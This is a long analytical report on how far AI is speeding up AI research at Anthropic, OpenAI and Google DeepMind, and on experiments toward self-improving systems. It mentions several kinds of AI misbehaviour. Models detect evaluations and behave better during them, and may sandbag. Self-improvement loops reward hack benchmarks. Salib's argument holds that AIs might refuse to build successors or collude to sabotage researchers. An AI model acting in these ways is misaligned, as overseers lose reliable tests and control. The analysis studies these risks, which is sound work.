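The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative. Capability has no natural unit, so measuring it requires an assumption about how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. The larger the assumed gap, the more a model appears to have improved when it starts solving those tasks. Because the newest models are the ones solving them, the assumption affects the estimate of recent progress, which METR compares with past progress. At the bottom of the range there is hardly any acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

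METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so benchmarks would understate their abilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, had raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise more for its own internal benchmarks and so inflate its scores. It is hard to choose between these possibilities on the public evidence.

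Another possibility was that Mythos Preview, an unusually large model, had caused a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. METR found this less plausible after adding newer unreleased models, which continued the faster trend. dprkay's fit suggests both a one-time jump and a faster trend. The difference matters for competition because rivals can catch up after a one-time jump, but a company that is improving faster keeps extending its lead unless they speed up too.

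### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A steeper trend line does not show why progress sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration of about the same size in April 2024, when AI was doing little research. The best score on its index began to rise 90% faster. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling is in addition to that earlier acceleration.

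METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the new acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

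The 80% also means that AI itself has not doubled the pace. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the company would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies its progress by about 1.6.

This helps explain why Anthropic's public position could sound more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, Benzinga (2026) reported. It had also become less confident of this, because models were starting to do so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer registered improvement. The private version of the report, which METR read, was closer to METR's view. It gave a central estimate of just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested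 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop a further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the present pace to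 AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the missing details could help rivals speed up, but did not endorse it. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked about the redactions in November. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding the details made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

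The redactions protect Anthropic commercially, so its stated reason for them deserves some suspicion. If the reason is sincere, Anthropic believes that rivals could go faster by learning what it knows. That matters for the incentive to race, because a lead built on such knowledge is valuable while the knowledge stays secret but could disappear quickly once it gets out.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

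OpenAI published a measure of a different kind on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining but before later training. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss. For a text cut into $N$ small pieces it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would get 0. OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

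According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability (a geometric average) given to the right piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The measure is hard to interpret partly because these steps look small. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

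*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next window would take around three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

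Any acceleration here is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of computing power than the last. Steady growth in computing power should therefore make loss fall more and more slowly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare support from a closed company for the view that pretraining has not plateaued.

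The factor of seven is still a bad estimate of how much faster AI is progressing, because it depends on a very slow baseline. The baseline slope of 0.022 gives a total gain of about 0.08 from 2022 to early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Progress before 2026 was therefore far from steady, and the ratio could change a lot depending on which models from that period are included. For example, if some of them were small models that OpenAI built to be cheap, they would flatten the slope without showing that research was slow.

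The text is also code from one company, so the record might overstate progress on other kinds of text. It leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's objection to loss limits implies. The slope doesn't show how much progress came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms, or whether AI helped find those algorithms. The record does add a second company and a second kind of measure to METR's assessment, and its break came about four months after the one at Anthropic.

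Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. OpenAI probably gives up less by publishing the figures than Anthropic would by lifting its redactions, because rivals can learn from a loss figure how far ahead OpenAI is, but not how to catch up.

### Code, experiments and agents

Measures of daily work show much larger changes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points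 in six months, to 76% in May. It adds that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Even if every line were as good as before, the gain would be smaller than eightfold. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, reviews and deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and nothing else, the same work takes 65% as long, which is a gain of about 1.5 times. Even if the coding took no time at all, the gain would be only about 1.7 times.

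Claude's share of the code, more than 80% by May, is an even worse measure of how much AI speeds up research. It mostly shows who types the code. It also can't exceed 100%, so it could rise only a little more even if research sped up tenfold next year.

OpenAI has tried to measure how often its agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so the second kind of work will hold up a research project that needs both.

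OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This spending is an input to research, and it could double because agents have become more useful or because researchers have started to leave more of them running on ideas that probably won't work.

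OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the growth in code and experiments is consistent with a meaningful acceleration, but that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

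### What staff report

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask the people who use the models. In the spring, Anthropic's research staff estimated a gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. A survey that METR helped produce found a gain of about twofold. METR (2026) noted in July that both surveys came with warnings against taking the number at face value. In October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to answer informal polls on the company's chat system, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

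METR had already criticised an earlier survey in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and therefore posed very little risk of this kind. METR found that the results provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, and randomized trials give a separate reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

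Staff who report a fourfold gain may also mean something other than a fourfold increase in their overall productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff that did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain that large at Anthropic very unlikely. An employee who says "four times" might instead mean that the tasks they hand to Claude take a quarter of the time, or might be counting work they would not have bothered with before. The researchers who used to skip slow experiments presumably skipped the least promising ones first, so doing all of them now adds less than the number of experiments suggests.

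Surveys can also give different impressions of how capable AI is, because a tool can save people a lot of time without being able to do their job. In the spring, when the average reported gain was fourfold, only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it.

### From faster staff to faster progress

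Cotra uses a short calculation to explain how an eightfold rise in code, a twelvefold gain reported by staff and a doubling of progress could all be roughly correct. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, total progress doubles only when progress in algorithms triples (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

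Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company can't run more experiments, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling that progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as the company uses up the easy ones faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast, which she notes is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speedup that staff report.

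The match is weak confirmation, because the square root comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and the answer is very sensitive to that assumption. A tripling would need less than five times the labour if labour had a weight of 70%, but almost forty times if it had a weight of 30%. The right weight is part of the same dispute about scarce computing power that makes the returns to research so uncertain, and neither emoji votes nor benchmark slopes can settle it. Cotra's calculation is more convincing as an explanation of why staff can feel enormously faster while models improve only twice as fast.

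Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found none in one of them, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The acceleration may therefore be strongest on the kinds of task that companies train for. These include many things that customers want, but benchmark scores don't measure sales.

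None of these numbers measures profit. A company that doubled its rate of progress would gain no lead if its rivals doubled theirs, and an internal lead would earn nothing directly until the company released a product. Faster research also costs money. At $23,000 a day, one researcher's agents would cost almost $6 million over 250 working days at customer prices, although OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. Whether the spending earns back its cost depends on how much customers will pay for a better model and how soon a competitor sells one as good.

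## Experiments on the technical barriers to continuous self-improvement

A company that improves its models twice as fast still improves them in steps, selling one frozen model while its staff prepare the next. Several technical barriers stand in the way of continuous improvement. Researchers have tested many of them separately, usually on models much smaller than frontier models. These experiments can isolate causes better than data from inside a company can, but a barrier may be more or less serious in a frontier model, and a fix may work better or worse.

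### Updating a model without damaging it

The most direct form of continuous improvement would be for a deployed model to learn from its work every day. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training on new data also disturbs what it learned before.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how well a small open model retained earlier facts after learning new ones in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught it twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, then tested it on the first nineteen. Some questions required the model to use a fact and not just repeat it, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. The model got 1% of these questions right when the researchers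 had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

Forgetting depended on how they taught the later facts. In a second experiment, they taught one fact and then ten more. When they taught the ten as repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact ended up below 10%, however carefully they had taught it. When they taught the ten through varied examples, it stayed between 44% and 48%. A developer can therefore protect old knowledge by teaching new facts through varied examples, which takes little effort when an AI writes them. Forgetting was also incomplete. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the sentence stating that fact.

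Still, 46% after twenty facts is poor, given that a deployed assistant might have to learn thousands a day. Adding a penalty that pushed successive updates into separate parts of the parameter space made no clear difference. When the same model had the fact in its prompt, it answered 91% of questions acceptably, though on a more lenient marking scheme. This is probably one reason why companies store memories as text, which works well enough that they can wait for continual learning to improve.

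Some of the forgetting may have a narrow cause. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced it to the parameters that produce words that rarely appear in the new data. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Adding replay (mixing old training data in with the new) raised this to about 80% in a test with Korean text. Han and colleagues designed the change for people who don't have the original data, but frontier developers have theirs and can use both methods if they pay for the extra computing.

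Other researchers have let the model decide how to update itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains on the list. The model then answers questions without the passage, and the system reinforces the lists that led to better answers. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. Training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave slightly lower accuracy than SEAL. But accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that measures how much forgetting each update causes and rejects or shrinks those that cause too much.

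SEAL is also slow, because scoring a list requires training a copy of the model on it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Even for a model with only 7 billion parameters, one round of 250 lists would take two to three hours if they were scored one after another.

A newer method edits the parameters without any training. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model its own parameters, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and edited its parameters to weaken that pattern. It then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new mathematics problems. The model did improve itself, but probably at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics.

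None of these experiments shows a frontier model learning for months without forgetting anything, but they do show several ways to reduce forgetting, most of which require extra computing power. Forgetting therefore seems more likely to make continuous learning expensive than to prevent it.

### Training on a model's own output

Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that frontier models will have used up all public human text by 2028. A company that runs short could train on text that its models write, but this risks model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a language model on the output of the last.

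When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first. If one sentence in a thousand contains an unusual word, and the next model learns from a thousand sentences written by the present model, the chance that none of them contains the word is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Once the word is lost, later models cannot recover it from their predecessors, so losses accumulate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate barrier from poor judgement, since it would affect even a model that understood itself perfectly.

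This kind of collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that errors stop accumulating if each generation's output is added to the original human data instead of replacing it. Companies have no reason to delete their archives, so a frontier developer is unlikely to suffer the full effect by accident.

Checking answers is another defence, because a developer can discard output that fails. In SEAL, a model trained on lists it had written, without any selection, reached 39.7% accuracy. Selecting lists by the answers they led to raised this to 47.0%. The extra information came from outside the model, in the questions and reference answers. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and further rounds added less and less. Checking also doesn't ensure variety, since a filter that accepts only correct proofs could still accept many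 versions of the same one.

Without an outside check, repeated self-revision runs out quickly. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of scientific papers over and over. It made most of its changes in the first few rounds and then hardly any. (The experiment left the model's parameters alone, so this isn't model collapse.)

The shortage of outside information is more serious in some subjects than in others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that the need for real-world data will greatly slow AI down, Transformer reported in 2025. Tom Davidson replied that AI research is an exception because the companies produce the relevant data themselves. Every experiment an AI company runs provides new evidence about what works, as do the records of how its researchers chose it, so the barrier is lowest in AI research, the field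 that the self-improvement loop needs most.

### Programs that improve programs

A system can also improve without changing its parameters, by rewriting the code around the model or the code that trains it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known case. A user supplies a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models suggest changes to them. The evaluator runs and scores the results, a database stores them, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

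AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened the training of the models AlphaEvolve itself runs on by 1%. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so this piece must have taken up roughly 5% of the training. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced its running time to nothing, training would have been only 5% shorter. Continued improvement therefore requires finding other pieces of code to speed up, each of which offers its own limited saving. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which schedules work in data centres, recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, which is worth an enormous amount of money but is a small step towards an intelligence explosion.

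Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update lists many new uses but no further reduction in Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the system is still making that training faster or the gains have levelled off.

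AlphaEvolve is unlikely to give Google a long lead by itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google also sells AlphaEvolve, and made it generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

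AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

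1. Pick a parent from the archive of all working agents so far, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts and propose one change to itself.
3. Have it make that change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

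After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as more precise editing tools and making several attempts before choosing the best. These changes also helped when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, with the first agent solving 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

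In a control run, the original agent made all the changes to the other agents and never got better at making them. Progress was good at first but tapered off quickly, so improving the agent that makes the changes did matter. One run of the full system took about two weeks, and its best agent was still behind the best commercial ones. The researchers didn't know whether a longer run would have helped, and they expected the frozen model to limit how far the agent could improve.

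Its successors mostly change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which two parent agents at a time pool their experience.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, changed something more basic. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed, handwritten procedure for deciding what to improve. It also relies on a happy coincidence, since an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing itself. An agent that got better at poetry would not. A hyperagent can rewrite the improvement procedure as well. Its median scores on new tasks, over five runs, were:

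| Task | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Same, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The improvement in the first row looks larger than it was, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but even matching that version is notable because the system did the adapting itself. Hyperagents did about as well as the original on coding.

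Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer by taking hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and having them build a grader for olympiad mathematics. The original agent made no progress in 50 rounds, while the evolved ones made substantial progress. They had learned general ways to make improvements, such as keeping records of what had worked. This is the best evidence here that a system can improve its own ability to improve. It is still far from runaway self-improvement, and the researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The language models stayed frozen, and people set fixed tests and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parent agents.

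### Whether AI speeds up skilled people

Automated research also has to succeed in the large, messy projects that skilled people work on. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI assistance in such projects. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

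That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect (the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers refused to take part at all, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed.

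The trial is therefore weak evidence about frontier companies in late 2026, whose staff use much better models. Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code that its researchers' output had more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These time estimates are rough because AI models made them, but their direction fits the other evidence.

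Benchmarks of research tasks have a similar problem. In 2025, AI did better than people for the first two hours on METR's RE-Bench, a set of self-contained research problems, and then fell behind. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, found that METR's main set of tasks was nearly saturated. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. So METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, as well as developers who would work without AI. A test that a model has nearly maxed out can't show whether the next model has hit a barrier.

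### Improving the score instead of the system

Every loop described so far keeps whatever scores well, including versions that were lucky or that exploited a flaw in the test. Luck alone can raise a score substantially. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 50 tasks, with an independent 30% chance of solving each one. The top scorer will typically solve about 45% of the tasks, even though all the agents are equally good.

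Something like this probably happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided its search on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. The same agent's score on the full benchmark rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. A company can fix this kind of error by testing on more tasks, which costs money.

Flaws in the test are harder to fix, since more testing of the same kind repeats them. Salib (2024) recounts in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs that lost points for dying in a video game learned to crash the game just before they would have lost. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the real project. A loop that optimises for SWE-bench would produce more of these changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the Darwin Gödel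 Machine's loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

Good evaluators exist for some problems. When AlphaEvolve redesigned a chip circuit, engineers could verify that the new circuit computed the same thing as the old one. Google DeepMind needed only hours to set up most of its experiments on open mathematical problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. At that rate, writing the evaluator could take longer than the search. A model could write its own tests, as Zweiger and colleagues suggest for SEAL, but then its blind spots would affect both its work and the tests.

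### Testing every new version

Whoever improves a model also has to check that the new version is safe. Part of this is easy to automate. STABLE's gate checks each update for forgetting, and a developer could add other quick tests. Dangerous behaviour is much harder to test for. METR says that models can typically detect when they are being tested, and that they behave better during tests. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether they are feasible. It also has to watch for models that cheat or deliberately underperform.

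If development speeds up but testing doesn't, a company gains more speed by skipping tests. Suppose a company takes 20 weeks to develop a version and 4 to test it. Skipping the tests would let it produce versions 1.2 times as fast. If AI then cuts development to 4 weeks and testing still takes 4, skipping the tests would double the pace. The company would then be much more tempted to skip them, even though their safety benefit hasn't fallen and has probably risen.

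### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in 2024 that the AI itself might be a barrier to self-improvement. People who fear advanced AI usually reason that it is hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend (alignment), and that a very capable system with other goals would be dangerous to them. Salib points out that an AI considering whether to build a better AI faces the same problem. A successor with different goals would compete with it for resources and would probably win.

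Salib argues that an AI may be unable to simply copy its goal into a successor, because the goal it acquired in training may differ from the one its designers wrote down. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it makes them by bending wire. It might come to value bending. If it then trains a better system with the same reward, that system might discover casting and come to value that instead. The first AI would see this as a waste of metal. To prevent it, the first AI would have to find its own acquired goals among billions of parameters, a problem that human researchers have not solved.

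The outcome then depends on which ability AIs gain first: improving AI, recognising the risk in doing so, or aligning the result. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument but few can do AI research, and that alignment is the hardest. He therefore expects AIs to become wary of self-improvement before they can do it safely. He predicts progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might even agree among themselves to sabotage human researchers.

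The prediction has not been tested fairly, because it concerns AIs that match an average person at every kind of mental work and act on their own goals. But the early signs are against it. GPT-4 could already explain the risk in 2024, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. Nothing in the public record suggests that reluctance slowed Claude.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It gave several frontier models tools for changing themselves and, in one version, asked them to improve their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. If models feared more capable successors, they might settle on a final version soonest when asked to become more capable. Grok-4 did the reverse: it settled when it could describe its identity and kept making changes when asked to improve. This is weak evidence,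 because a new prompt is a much smaller change than a new model.

A bigger problem for Salib's argument is that the company decides whether to build a successor, not the AI. If a model refused to work on its successor, the company could retrain it or use another one, and competition would favour models that cooperate. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals might also do better by helping if the company was going to build a successor anyway, since it could then influence the result. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, and explicitly excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI. These two cases cover most of what frontier developers are doing now. His argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI would start a runaway loop on its own, but very little reason to expect an AI to stop a company that wants one.

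### Which barriers a company could remove

Only a few of these barriers are physical. Training runs and experiments take time on scarce chips, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and speeding up code that takes 5% of training time can't save more than that 5%. Competition makes companies buy more chips, but that eases only the shortage of chips.

A rich company can reduce most of the other barriers by paying for replay, varied training examples, fresh data, larger test sets and months of expert work on an evaluator. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because a model that forgets its old skills or trains on bad data is a worse product. Competition therefore tends to reduce these barriers, and a government that counted on forgetting or model collapse to keep AI development slow would be relying on problems that every frontier developer is trying to solve.

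A company can skip safety testing and still have a product that sells. It can also skip checking whether a high score reflects a real improvement, if customers would take a while to notice a flaw. Competition is therefore most likely to remove these barriers first.

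## Market and staff evidence on the strength of the incentive

Competition pushes a company to cut its safety tests only if customers and investors reward faster improvement. The best public evidence of that reward comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has not listed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 2027 as the expected date.

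### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, the document that a company publishes for investors before it lists. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, more than in the whole of 2025. The second quarter also brought Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, of $974 million. (It still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, mostly because it had to revalue notes that convert into its soaring shares.)

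In spring 2026, Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, which was growing about tenfold. Combined revenue at the frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd likes revenue because it is harder to game than a benchmark. But the total can grow faster even if neither company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it over time. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the total and about 6.8-fold when it has half.

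These figures are good evidence that better models sell, but they are little help in judging whether automating research is profitable. Anthropic grew more than tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code until early 2025. Customers pay for a better model however it was made, so the incentive to automate research comes from the hope of getting that model sooner.

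### What Anthropic sold to investors

Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, about 25 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

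Investors clearly expect enormous growth. It is much harder to tell how much of the share price reflects a lead over OpenAI and Google, since an investor who expected all three companies to do equally well might also have bought the shares.

According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. It adds that capabilities may then advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures to match. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warns that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

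On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic used the same phrase in June for what amounts to full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

A prospectus's general warning about competitors is weak evidence, because almost every company includes one. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one that they left out. The link between closing the loop and survival is stronger evidence because it isn't standard wording, but it comes from Mowshowitz's paraphrase. Anthropic also had a reason to present its plan as essential, since it wanted investors to fund it.

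Those investors can't order the company to race. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose.

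Investors can still exert pressure through the price they charge for money. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), such pressure helps explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period even though its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days. This is plausible, but the founders had the votes to choose a longer period.

### How a better model pays for the next one

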